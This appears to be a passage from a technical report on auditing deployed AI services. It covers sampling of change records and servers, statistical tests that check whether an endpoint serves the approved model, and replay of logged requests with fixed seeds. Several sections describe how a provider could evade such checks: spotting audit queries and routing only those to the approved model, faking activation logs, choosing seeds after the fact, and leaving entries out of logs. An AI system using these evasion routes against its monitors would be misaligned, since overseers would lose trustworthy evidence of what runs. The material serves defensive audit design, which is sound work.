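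An unrecorded emergency change tends to leave traces elsewhere. Engineers often make these changes with tools that give them far more access than usual, and the use of those tools should appear in the access logs. The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to compare the list of emergency changes with monitoring alerts, incident logs and customer reports. If an alert started at 1:30 a.m. and stopped at 2:10, but the change register has no entry for that night, the auditor should ask what stopped it.

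A company can also avoid a required test by classifying a large change as a small one. Under the British Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards*, an approved test house checks for this each year by taking a random sample of major and minor game updates and confirming whether each one needed external testing. The operator may correct any problems the audit finds, but the final report must still include them. This reporting rule seems a good one for AI audits too, since a problem may have affected users for months before it was corrected.

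### How many changes and servers to check

A company may make thousands of changes a year, so the auditor usually checks a random sample. If a share *p* of all changes broke the rules, the probability that a sample of *n* changes contains none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5% and *n* at 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, and it is lower for any higher *p*. An auditor who finds no violations in a sample of 59 can therefore state with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all changes broke the rules.

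The PCAOB gives nearly the same example. Finding no deviations in a sample of 60 can support a tolerable rate of 5%, while finding two or more may not. A single deviation among 59 changes raises the upper limit on the deviation rate from 5% to about 7.8%. An auditor who wants to allow for one deviation and conclude that the rate is below 5% has to plan a sample of 93. The total number of changes hardly matters unless it is small, so a sample of 59 supports the same conclusion for 2,000 changes as for 200,000.

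This is a weak conclusion for AI systems. If the company made 2,000 changes, a rate just below 5% would mean that almost 100 broke the rules, and a single edit to a system prompt was enough to cause the Grok incident. A sample of 59 has just under a 3% chance of including any particular change out of 2,000. The auditor should therefore examine every change to the weights, system prompt, filters and routing, and sample only the rest. The PCAOB standard has a similar rule for account balances, under which auditors should individually examine any item for which they cannot justify the risk of relying on a sample.

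Suppose a company has 10,000 servers and 100 of them (1%) run unapproved weights. A random sample of 300 servers will include none of those 100 about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. If only ten servers run unapproved weights, a sample of 300 will include none of them about 74% of the time, and an auditor would need to check roughly 2,600 servers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

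Hashing is easy to automate, so the company can check every server itself and leave the auditor to test the checking tool. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that auditors introduce a mismatched file in a controlled test to see whether the alarm goes off. They should also check whether anyone responded to past alarms.

The auditor should choose the sample from the whole period under audit and from every place where the system runs. Some faults in Anthropic's 2025 incidents affected only servers with one company's chips. If a company uses three cloud platforms, checking 300 servers spread across all three gives the auditor much less evidence about any one platform than checking 300 servers on that platform would.

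### Changes and servers missing from the list

All these figures assume that the list the auditor samples from is complete. Suppose the company's inventory lists 10,000 servers with the right weights, but one team has started another 400 with different weights for a trial and has not added them. Nearly 4% of the servers then have the wrong weights, but no sample from the inventory, however large, will include one of them. Likewise, an auditor who samples 59 changes from the change register and finds them all properly approved learns nothing about changes that nobody registered.

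Financial auditors have long had this problem with unrecorded debts. The PCAOB standard explains that sampling the recorded items cannot reveal the omitted ones, so the auditor has to start from a source that includes them. To find unrecorded bills, for example, an auditor can trace later payments back to the accounts.

For servers, such a source might be the cloud provider's invoice or the list of machines that receive users' requests. For changes, it might be the deployment log. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to collect releases from model registries, version-control systems and deployment logs, and cross-check them against the change records. If the parcel company's register lists 140 changes and its deployment log shows 143 releases, the auditor should look at the three extra releases before drawing any sample.

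The auditor can also start from the approved baseline and apply every recorded change in order. The result should match the running system, and any difference points to an unrecorded change. But this comparison misses a change that someone made and then reversed. The Grok edit lasted only a few hours, so an auditor checking a week later would have needed that day's log to detect it.

Settings outside the release system are easy to overlook. A company might keep its system prompt, or the share of requests that go to a backup model, in a database that staff can edit through a web page. An edit takes effect immediately without a release, so the deployment log has no entry for it and the hashes of the released files still match. Traces of the edit are in the database's edit history and login records. The auditor should export the live settings and compare them with the approved ones, as GAO recommends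 for computer systems generally. If the database keeps no edit history, the auditor can check only the current settings and should report that earlier ones can't be verified.

These searches are reliable only if the people making the changes cannot alter the logs. An engineer who can both release a model and delete entries from the deployment log can make both sources agree. The auditor should find out who has permission to edit each log, and whether the company immediately sends a copy to a system run by other staff.

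### A correct file may not be the one in use

A correct file on disk does not show that the system is using it to answer users. The command that starts the server may point to a different folder, or the software may convert the weights while loading them. A running server normally keeps using the weights it has loaded until it restarts, even if someone replaces the file. The router may also send some requests to servers that hold a different model.

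Some of these differences leave traces on the server. The auditor can read the start command to see which folder it names, and compare the time of the last restart with the date of the file. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying a model's signature just before loading it from disk into memory, which leaves less time for someone to swap the file. If the serving software does this at every start and logs the result, the auditor can check the log for each server in the sample.

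But this evidence comes from the company's own software, and someone who can replace the weights may be able to replace that software too. Proof of what is in memory has to come from the hardware or cryptography. Without that proof, the auditor has to test the answers that users receive.

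## Testing the running service by sending it queries

The auditor can test a running service by sending it prompts and comparing its answers with those of a reference copy of the approved system. One different answer doesn't prove that the service is running a different system, because the approved system might also answer differently on a second try. The auditor therefore has to compare how often the two systems give each answer.

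Statisticians start such a comparison from a null hypothesis, which here is that the systems match. For every prompt *x* in the test and every possible answer *y*:

P_service(*y* | *x*) = P_approved(*y* | *x*)

The auditor rejects the hypothesis that the running service matches the approved system if the observed answers would be very unlikely under it. Rejecting it when the systems match is a false alarm, and failing to reject it when they differ is a miss. The auditor sets the false alarm rate in advance, commonly at 5%. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a given difference, and it rises with the size of the difference and the number of prompts. If a test has 20% power, four out of five services with that difference would pass, so passing is weak evidence that the difference is absent.

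A 5% false alarm rate is too high for routine use. An auditor who tested an unchanged system every week would expect two or three false alarms a year, so it makes sense to set a stricter limit or to repeat the test before reporting a mismatch.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, framed the problem this way and proposed a test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. It needs a score *k* for how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The score that worked best simply counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. If *a* and *a′* are answers from the reference copy, and *b* and *b′* are answers from the service, then:

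MMD² = mean *k*(*a*, *a′*) + mean *k*(*b*, *b′*) − 2 × mean *k*(*a*, *b*)

Suppose two answers from the same system agree at 20 of 50 positions on average. If two answers from different systems also agree at 20 on average, the result is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If they agree at only 17, the result is 20 + 20 − 34 = 6.

Chance alone will move the result away from zero, so the auditor uses a permutation procedure to estimate how far. The auditor mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two new groups of the original sizes, computes the distance again, and repeats this many times. If the systems match, the labels "reference" and "service" are arbitrary, so the real distance shouldn't stand out from the shuffled ones. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.012, and the auditor rejects, at the 5% level, the null hypothesis that the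 systems match.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. More than half the time, it also detected a short round of extra training on 1,000 examples, even when the training was on code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

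Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One endpoint's answers differed from the real Llama 3 8B's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang, a coauthor, co-founded that company. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider saw the work before its release.

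### Small changes barely show in the text

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways to detect substitutions that a provider might make to save money. They trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit quantised copies, using 10,000 training examples per version. Accuracy was about 50%, the level of chance, for all four models. The same kind of classifier had reached about 98% in earlier work on telling different models apart, so it can detect a swap to a different model but not to a quantised copy. Benchmarks were little help either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%.

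Asking a model what it is doesn't work well. In tests, models could usually name their family and developer, but they correctly stated their size or numerical format less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling a model that it was Llama made even the family name unreliable. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, even though nobody was trying to deceive anyone.

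The MMD test also did worse here than in the original paper. Against 8-bit copies of smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the same as rejecting at random. It detected 8-bit copies of larger models more often, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the copy, its power fell to about 5% for them too. The original paper's 77.4% may be higher partly because it was a median over several changes, including watermarks and 4-bit weights, which alter the text more than 8-bit weights do.

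Some services return token probabilities along with the text. Cai and colleagues consider these the strongest evidence available from software alone, because they can reveal quantisation or a minor version change if the auditor has a reference copy. However, the same weights gave slightly different probabilities on different chips and serving software. The main problem is access, since a provider that dislikes the test can stop returning the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens and Anthropic returned none.

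### Questions that separate one model from another

Later tests get more information from plain text by asking questions that models answer differently, so that the pattern of answers serves as a behavioural fingerprint. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five trivial questions that ask the model to choose from a list of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often. The auditor asks each question 50 times and compares the answer frequencies with those in 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service. In a closer study of four models, more than 99.5% of the decisions were correct, and each audit cost $0.003 to $0.048.

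But the favourites also change with the instructions. The test rejected an unchanged DeepSeek model at least 99% of the time after a system prompt was added asking for lower-case answers or a particular data format. A changed system prompt is a real finding in a configuration audit, but the auditor can't tell from this test whether the prompt or the model has changed.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for "knowledge-boundary fingerprinting", uses obscure facts. It has the reference model propose numerical facts near the limit of what it knows, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and keeps the questions that the model answers the same way every time. The answers may be wrong, because a mistake that one model repeats and others don't make is just as useful as a correct answer.

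The test then repeats every question to the reference model to measure how often its new answers contradict its earlier ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, they did on 4.3% of 681 questions. The test checks whether the service's mismatch rate is significantly higher than a cautious upper estimate of the reference model's rate. Services sold as Opus 4.6 on five reseller platforms had mismatch rates from 4.3% to 47.9%.

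In the main experiment, with 16 endpoints, KBF caught all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price class or a cheaper one, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of the right model. It caught 72 of 85 substitutions by a model in a higher price class. A reseller has little reason to make these, but a configuration auditor has to report them too. An audit cost $0.24 for Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra. On eleven reseller platforms, KBF flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, ten of them sold as Claude.

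KBF also tolerates changes in settings. In 30 trials, the right model ran with various role prompts, temperatures (the setting for randomness) and added documents. KBF raised no false alarms, while the MMD test raised 29. Because of this tolerance, KBF also flagged none of nine services running quantised weights. An auditor can use KBF to identify which model is running, but it gives little evidence of whether the rest of the configuration matches the baseline.

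### Honest services differ too

If the approval allows a range of configurations, the service passes if it matches any of them. The null hypothesis is then composite, meaning it covers several distributions, and the auditor should reject it only if the answers fit none of them. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale by accepting both 32-bit and 16-bit weights. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to 16 to 19 configurations that differ in temperature, sampling limits, default system prompt, numerical format and penalties for repeating words.

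Their method relies on a difference in how the answers change. A new temperature makes all the answers somewhat more or less surprising to the approved model, whereas an occasional substitute produces a few answers that are very surprising. The auditor runs each answer through the approved weights and computes:

*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Surprise here is the negative logarithm of each token's probability, summed over the answer. The software picks the temperature that brings the total of these scores closest to zero, which removes the shift common to all the answers. It then counts the answers with a score above 3. The limit on this count is the most lenient result from running the same procedure on every allowed configuration. In one experiment, the limit was seven answers out of 200.

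On 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of 200 requests went to another model, the power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. The MMD test had no power against the main substitutes once the researchers recalibrated it to accept the same range of configurations.

A wide range of approved settings makes the service both easier to change and harder to test. If the baseline fixes the temperature and system prompt exactly, the auditor has fewer output distributions to allow for and can detect smaller differences.

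### Conversations that change hands

A reseller could also serve the first few turns of a conversation with the right model and the rest with a cheaper one. Each new request includes the whole conversation so far, so the later turns cost the most. Tian calculates that switching models after the fourth of eight turns would save 52 to 61% of the bill.

Switching models partway through a conversation would make the substitute harder to detect, because a model that continues another model's conversation picks up that model's style. When DeepSeek was substituted for Claude Sonnet, a classifier detected it 97% of the time, but only 72% of the time after a mid-conversation switch. For Claude Haiku substituted for Sonnet, the detection rate fell from 87% to 54%.

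Long conversations also cause false alarms. Tian tested nine models that hadn't been swapped, comparing their answers late in a conversation with reference answers from new conversations. An MMD test rejected each model in 55 to 100% of repetitions, because the approved model behaves differently after a long conversation and the reference answers didn't reflect that.

Tian's method, LINEUP, sends the same conversation to the official model four times and ranks the service's reply among these four references by how typical it is of the approved model. If the service is running the approved model, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places. It would come last one time in five, so a single last place is weak evidence of a different model. The test therefore combines the ranks from all four turns of the conversation. A service running the approved model would come last on all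 four turns in only one of 625 conversations.

For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, LINEUP wrongly rejected 5.6% of honest conversations and caught 81% of those with a substitute model. Auditing one Sonnet conversation took 16 extra calls and cost about $0.45. The auditor has to collect the references at about the same time as the replies. In an earlier run with a gap of two to four days, the test rejected three of 24 honest conversations.

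The changes LINEUP detects depend on how it scores typicality. It was largely insensitive to 8-bit weights, a new temperature or an added system prompt when it used a classifier trained to tell models apart, but it rejected a temperature change every time when it used the approved model's own token probabilities. A configuration auditor would usually want the stricter score, at least for settings that the baseline fixes exactly.

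### When only some requests go elsewhere

If a service sends a random share *r* of its requests to another model, any difference in average answers is *r* times what it would be under full substitution. For example, suppose the approved model picks "7" in 60% of its answers to a question and the substitute picks it in 40%. With full substitution, the gap is 20 percentage points. With a tenth of requests rerouted, the service picks "7" in 58% of its answers, so the gap is two points.

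The random error in a measured percentage falls with the square root of the number of answers, so detecting a gap one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many requests. The number needed grows roughly as 1/*r*². For a 5% false alarm rate and 95% power, the auditor in this example needs about 80 requests when *r* is 100%, 8,000 when it is 10%, and 800,000 when it is 1%. MMD² shrinks as *r*², so when *r* is 20% it is only 4% of its original value, which is why the test did so badly on Cai and colleagues' mixed samples.

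The experiments fit this rule fairly well. In simulations by Miao and colleagues of a service that rerouted half its requests, the error in the estimated share fell from 0.061 with 50 answers per question to 0.030 with 200, so four times the requests halved the error. The table gives the power of Mei and colleagues' test when the older Qwen3.6-27B replaced Qwen3.8-27B for some requests, with short answers:

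| Share rerouted | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| 10% | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| 25% | 40% | 73% | 96% |

Halving the share of rerouted requests from 10% to 5% while quadrupling the number of requests from 100 to 400 lowers the power only slightly, from 19% to 17%. Even with two rounds of questions, KBF also reached 95% power only when the service rerouted at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models.

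An auditor should work out how many requests the test needs before starting, because a test that finds nothing may have been too small to detect a substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proposes a pilot round to predict how hard a particular substitution will be to detect. The audit itself then reuses the pilot's answers.

Random querying is impractical for very small shares. Anthropic first planned to limit Fable 5 covertly on about 0.03% of traffic, and detecting a random share that small with the "7" question would take nearly 900 million requests. But those limits applied to one subject, building frontier models, so an auditor who sent only requests about it would have raised *r* enormously. It also helps if a single answer can reveal the substitute, for example through a phrase that the approved model never uses. The number of requests needed then grows only as 1/*r*,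 as it does when sampling servers. If every answer from the substitute contained the phrase, about 300 requests would usually be enough to catch a 1% share.

### If the provider can recognise the test

All these tests work only if the auditor gets the same service as everyone else. A provider that can recognise audit queries can send them to the approved model and all other queries to a different one, just as some cars switched on their full emissions controls only during tests. The auditor would then see a perfect match, no matter how many queries the test used.

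Many test questions are easy to recognise as tests. Tian trained a simple text classifier on several kinds, including questions about identity and random numbers, and it recognised 98% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of real users' requests. It recognised none of the KBF-style factual questions when trained without any examples of them, and 40% when trained with one. Auditors can make recognition harder, though not impossible, by writing new questions for each audit, using ordinary accounts, and choosing tests such as LINEUP and API-TAIL that work on ordinary requests.

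A check built into every answer wouldn't need special queries. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose one for services that show users a summary of the model's reasoning. Before deployment, the auditor uses a secret key to assign each approved model its own set of words, about 30% of the vocabulary. A small set of extra weights makes the model more likely to use those words in its summaries. The auditor later counts them in a published summary and checks whether the count is typical of the model the provider claims to be running.

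On models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, the method caught an average of 97.5 to 100% of substitutions, depending on the subject, with a 1% false alarm rate. Having another model rewrite the summaries cut the average to 79%. The method caught most 8-bit copies of the larger models but often missed those of the smallest.

The provider has to cooperate, and the check covers only the summary. A provider could write the summary with the approved model and the answer with a cheaper one. The extra weights would also be a new component of the system, so the baseline would have to include them.

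### What queries can hardly show

Many entries in a baseline have little or no effect on ordinary answers. For the invented parcel assistant, queries would probably not reveal a conversion from 16-bit to 8-bit weights. They would not show who may edit the help pages or whether the company deletes conversations after 90 days. A filter with a slightly higher blocking score would behave differently only on borderline messages. The auditor could discover that the refund limit had risen from €50 to €500 only by asking for a refund of more than €50, and the request might be granted. All of these are easier to check in the settings files and logs.

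Large changes can also go undetected. Mei and colleagues' test passed services running 4-bit weights almost every time when the answers were short, though it flagged some of them when the answers were longer. It was better at detecting an endpoint that added its own system prompt, which it flagged in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A query also tests only the route it takes, so even an ideal test sent through Anthropic's API would have missed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026.

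### What the approved weights add

A customer usually has only the official service for comparison, and it may change as well. Fang and colleagues retested 11 official or other fixed endpoints about six months after storing their answers. Ten were still consistent, but the mismatch rate for GLM-5 had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. A customer who compared a reseller with the official GLM-5 service at that point would not have known that the official service had changed. Answers saved at approval provide a fixed reference, but only for the prompts the customer saved.

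An auditor with the approved weights can keep a fixed reference copy and generate as many answers as needed, to any prompt and in every allowed configuration. In the rank-based uniformity test, as *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the auditor gets one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the local copy. If the systems match, the service's answer should be equally likely to fall at any rank among the local answers. The auditor can also use fresh, ordinary-looking prompts every time, which are harder to recognise as tests.

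With the weights, the auditor can also calculate the probability of every token in the service's answers, even if the service returns only text. When Mei and colleagues restricted their calculation to the 20 most likely tokens, about as many as the less restrictive services reveal, the test's power on long answers from Qwen fell from 69% to 8%. The full calculation took two to eight minutes on one chip for 200 answers, and the requests cost less than $0.16.

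Some substitutes are very hard to detect even when the auditor has the weights. When the older Qwen model ran on its developer's own platform and gave long answers, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the 400 requests were rerouted to it. For more sensitivity, the auditor can re-run recorded requests on the reference copy with the same random seed and check individual answers instead of comparing frequencies.

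## Re-running recorded requests on a reference copy

Query tests compare frequencies because the auditor doesn't know which random numbers the service used to pick its tokens. If the provider records the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, the auditor can check a single answer token by token. The check has four steps:

1. The provider logs every request: the exact input the model received, the tokens it produced, the sampling settings and the seed.
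2. The provider sends the auditor a hash of the log, which commits it to those entries.
3. The auditor draws a random sample, and the provider hands over the sampled entries.
4. The auditor runs them on the reference copy and compares the tokens it would have picked with the logged ones.

By the time the auditor chooses the sample, the provider has already answered the requests, so it can't give the audited ones special treatment.

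The auditor already has the whole answer, so the reference copy can process every position in one pass instead of generating the answer again one token at a time. *DiFR* reports that this is three to five times faster. At each position the copy continues from the logged text, so one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.

### Why the same input can give a different answer

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If it adds from left to right, each small number is rounded away and the total is 100. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 100 and 0.6, and the total rounds to 101.

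A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software chooses the order of additions to suit the batch's size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chip with two processing units. The chip splits a single row of numbers between the units to keep both busy, but when it has four rows to add, it gives each unit whole rows. The rounding of one user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), identified this varying load as the main reason services give different answers to the same input.

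The errors are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (*BlockLock*, 2026) ran the same request several times, with no other requests running alongside it. At the 280th step, one token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead, and the answers diverged from there. Xin, Feng and colleagues (*Detent*, 2026) found that changing only the load altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems.

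The results also depend on the type of chip, the software version and the number of chips that share the model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports tests in which two separate chips of the same type gave identical results, but a major update of NVIDIA's software libraries shifted the model's internal values by 1 to 5%.

### Making the service repeatable

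Serving software can remove the effect of load by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *EigenAI* (2026) points out that comparing two answers then only requires checking that they are identical. But a fixed order is rarely the fastest. Thinking Machines' first version had a slowdown of 61.5%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). LMSYS, which develops the SGLang serving software, reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. In 50 trials, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in a single test, while the repeatable mode always produced one.

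The slowdown from making outputs repeatable has shrunk a lot since then. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) still found that a single request needing a repeatable answer cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. By November, Xin and colleagues had reduced the time per token to 1.04–1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two widely used serving programs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that produces repeatable results for a large commercial model with minimal overhead.

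Qi and colleagues' method makes only chosen requests exactly repeatable and adds 0.5 to 0.8% to the response time of a standard set-up. This would suit a developer's own tests better than an audit, because the provider would know in advance which requests the auditor can check most strictly.

Cankaya's alternative leaves the service as it is and records the conditions it runs under. His re-runs gave identical bits when he kept the type of chip, the weights, the way the chips share the model, the software versions and the batch size at each step the same. The exception was some software for low-bit weights that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the provider has to log one extra whole number per step.

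An auditor who lacks the same chips can simulate them in software. Cankaya's program runs on ordinary processors and reproduced, bit for bit, the calculations of a small model on four types of NVIDIA chip. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, had already done this for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's computation.

Exact re-running lets the auditor use rounding errors to check baseline entries that can't be hashed, such as the parcel company's numerical format and type of chip. If the logged internal values match a re-run with the approved format on the approved chip, the auditor has good evidence that those entries are true.

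### Scoring answers that almost match

Many services run on several kinds of chip and don't record batch sizes, so the auditor has to distinguish harmless rounding differences from a real change. *DiFR*, short for "divergence from reference", uses the seed to tell them apart.

The sampling software in most serving programs starts with the model's score for each possible token, called a logit. It adds a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. The seed fixes the random numbers, so an auditor who has it can calculate which token the approved model should have picked. Usually only one token is valid, and when rounding makes a difference there are typically only two or three. An auditor without the seed would have to accept any plausible token.

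If *t* is the logged token, *r* the token the reference copy picks, *ℓ* the logit, *g* the random number and *T* the temperature, the score for that position is:

δ = (*ℓ*(*r*) + *T* × *g*(*r*)) − (*ℓ*(*t*) + *T* × *g*(*t*))

Suppose the totals are 4.22 for "grey", 4.20 for "blue" and 1.60 for "green". The reference copy picks "grey". If the log also has "grey", the score is 0. If it has "blue", the score is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it has "green", the score is 2.62, which would be hard to explain by rounding. The auditor caps very high scores, averages over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs on every kind of chip and software the baseline allows.

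A single token provides little evidence. In all but one of the honest set-ups in *DiFR*, at least 97% of tokens matched exactly, but 92 to 93% also matched when the model had 4-bit weights. Even with the wrong seed, 76 to 85% matched, because many tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain.

*DiFR* reports its results as AUC, the area under the curve of the share of altered systems caught against the false alarm rate. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from an altered system scores higher than one from an honest system. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, the AUC for detecting 4-bit weights was 0.9993 with 300 tokens, about half the length of an average answer.

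However, AUC also gives credit for catching altered systems at false alarm rates that no auditor would accept. *DiFR* therefore gives a stricter version that counts only rates below 1%. The table shows it for the same model, with honest runs on two kinds of chip. (The cache holds the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens.)

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
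|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The temperature change went undetected because the honest runs already differed so much from each other. When the auditor used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. That many tokens can also reveal 8-bit weights, which the query tests mostly missed.

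*DiFR* also simulated a fault a little like the one in Anthropic's token-picking code. For 1% of tokens, the software picked one of the top two candidates at random. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a plain average of the auditor's scores missed this fault, but counting only the most extreme scores caught it every time with 10,000 tokens. An auditor should therefore calculate several summaries of the same scores, since one that works well for detecting quantisation can miss a rare fault.

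As in the query tests, rerouting only some requests makes the change harder to detect in an average. But a single answer of several hundred tokens can be enough to detect a large change such as 4-bit weights, though not a smaller one such as an 8-bit cache.

Sampling is not random at temperature zero, so an outsider can use the method without the provider's seeds if the model's weights are openly available. *DiFR* tested five services selling Llama 3.1 8B in this way in November 2025. Groq's answers were close to those of the full 16-bit model. Cerebras and DeepInfra scored worse, probably in large part because both used an older prompt format and system prompt. A dishonest provider could pass this test by serving the right model only at temperature zero.

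### Recording the model's internal values

The provider can also log some of the activations, the numbers that the model computes on the way to each token. They change slightly even when the chosen token stays the same, so each token gives the auditor much more evidence. *DiFR* compresses thousands of activations into a few numbers with a shared random formula, and the auditor measures how far these are from the reference copy's. Using two tokens, this method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997, or 0.985 on the stricter measure. This version doesn't need the seed, but the provider has to modify its serving software.

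Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) designed the older method, TOPLOC, for companies that run open models for others. Once every 32 tokens, TOPLOC records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. Each record takes 258 bytes, compared with 768 for storing every value with its position, so a 600-token answer needs about 5 KB. In the paper's own tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, even when the auditor used different chips.

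*DiFR* found that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold misses smaller changes such as quantisation. TOPLOC did much better with a threshold fitted to each model, but it still needed 32 bytes per token to detect an 8-bit cache across two kinds of chip with an AUC of 0.999, while *DiFR* needed 7.25.

TOPLOC checks only the last layer, so it can miss changes that barely affect the final activations, such as small edits to the weights or a few swapped adjectives in the prompt. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a later method that also checks earlier layers, and reports an overhead below 1%. All these methods need the provider's cooperation.

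### Does a match prove that the model wrote the text?

Matching activations don't prove that the approved model wrote the answer. A provider could write the answer with another model, or by hand, then run the approved model over the finished text and log its activations. An auditor who re-ran the approved model on that text would get the same activations. *DiFR* acknowledges that a match proves only that the text and activations are consistent, but argues that faking the log this way saves no money because the provider still has to run the approved model. That argument is weaker if reading a text is three to five times faster than writing it, as the paper's own figures suggest, because a provider with a very cheap substitute could still save money. A provider might also have a motive other than cost, such as avoiding a safety filter's refusals.

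Matching tokens under a fixed seed are much stronger evidence, because another model would have to pick the same token at almost every position. But the provider must not be able to choose the seed after the answer is written. Suppose a substitute model writes a ten-token answer, and the approved model gives each of those tokens a 50% chance. About one seed in 1,000 would make the approved model produce the same answer, and the provider could find one quickly. With 50 such tokens, the search would be infeasible. The seed should therefore come from a rule fixed in advance, or from random numbers that the provider and the auditor each commit to before either reveals theirs.

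A match also doesn't show that the logged input was approved. The unauthorised Grok prompt of May 2025 would have passed this check, since only the instructions were wrong. The auditor must therefore separately compare the system prompt, tool descriptions and settings in each sampled entry with the baseline. For the parcel assistant, each entry must also include the text of any help page the model read.

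Finally, the log may differ from what the user received. A provider could send the user a cheap model's answer and log one from the approved model. *EigenAI* recommends hashing and signing each pair of prompt and answer. If users receive these signed records, the auditor can compare some of them with the log.

### Keeping the reference copy and the requests safe

The reference copy has to come from the approved files, not from the production system, and the auditor should check the files' hashes before each use. The weights of a leading model are a target for theft, so few developers would let an auditor take them away. The most practical compromise seems to be a separate machine on the developer's premises that the auditor controls and that has no outside connection.

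The requests are sensitive too, because people tell chatbots about their health, money and families. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes that the auditor hold only hashes of the records, while a protected facility re-runs selected records and gives the auditor the scores without showing anyone the text. Each record should include a secret random number before it is hashed, because otherwise anyone could guess a short message, hash the guess and see whether it matched.

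Deletion rules limit how far back the auditor can look. The parcel assistant deletes conversations after 90 days, so the auditor has to re-run them before then. The hashes can be kept and show how many records have been deleted, but the auditor can't re-run a request from its hash alone.

### Finding requests that are missing from the log

A provider could pass every check by leaving the substituted answers out of the log. If each entry includes the hash of the previous one, and the auditor regularly receives the latest hash, the provider can't remove an old entry without breaking the chain. This doesn't reveal requests that were never logged.

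The auditor can look for requests missing from the log by sending test requests from ordinary accounts and checking that each one was recorded. About 300 test requests would usually be enough to expose a provider that leaves out 1% of requests at random. As with unregistered servers and changes, the auditor can also compare the log with records kept for other purposes, such as customers' bills.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose putting devices on every cable into and out of the data centre to hash all the traffic and send the hashes to the auditor. Even a request missing from the provider's log would leave a hash, and the provider would have to produce the data behind any hash the auditor picked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests placing such devices closer to the chips, where they could record samples of the data and help show whether the chips had done only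 the declared work.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that re-running 3,200 random records gives a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records. At $3 per million tokens, re-running 3,200 records of 6,000 tokens each would cost about $58. But their own cost estimate takes the 3,200 records from 50 whole batches of 64, and a misconfigured server would affect whole batches at once. If 1% of batches came from such a server, a sample of 50 batches would include an affected batch only about 40% of the time. The auditor should therefore spread the sample over many servers and times.

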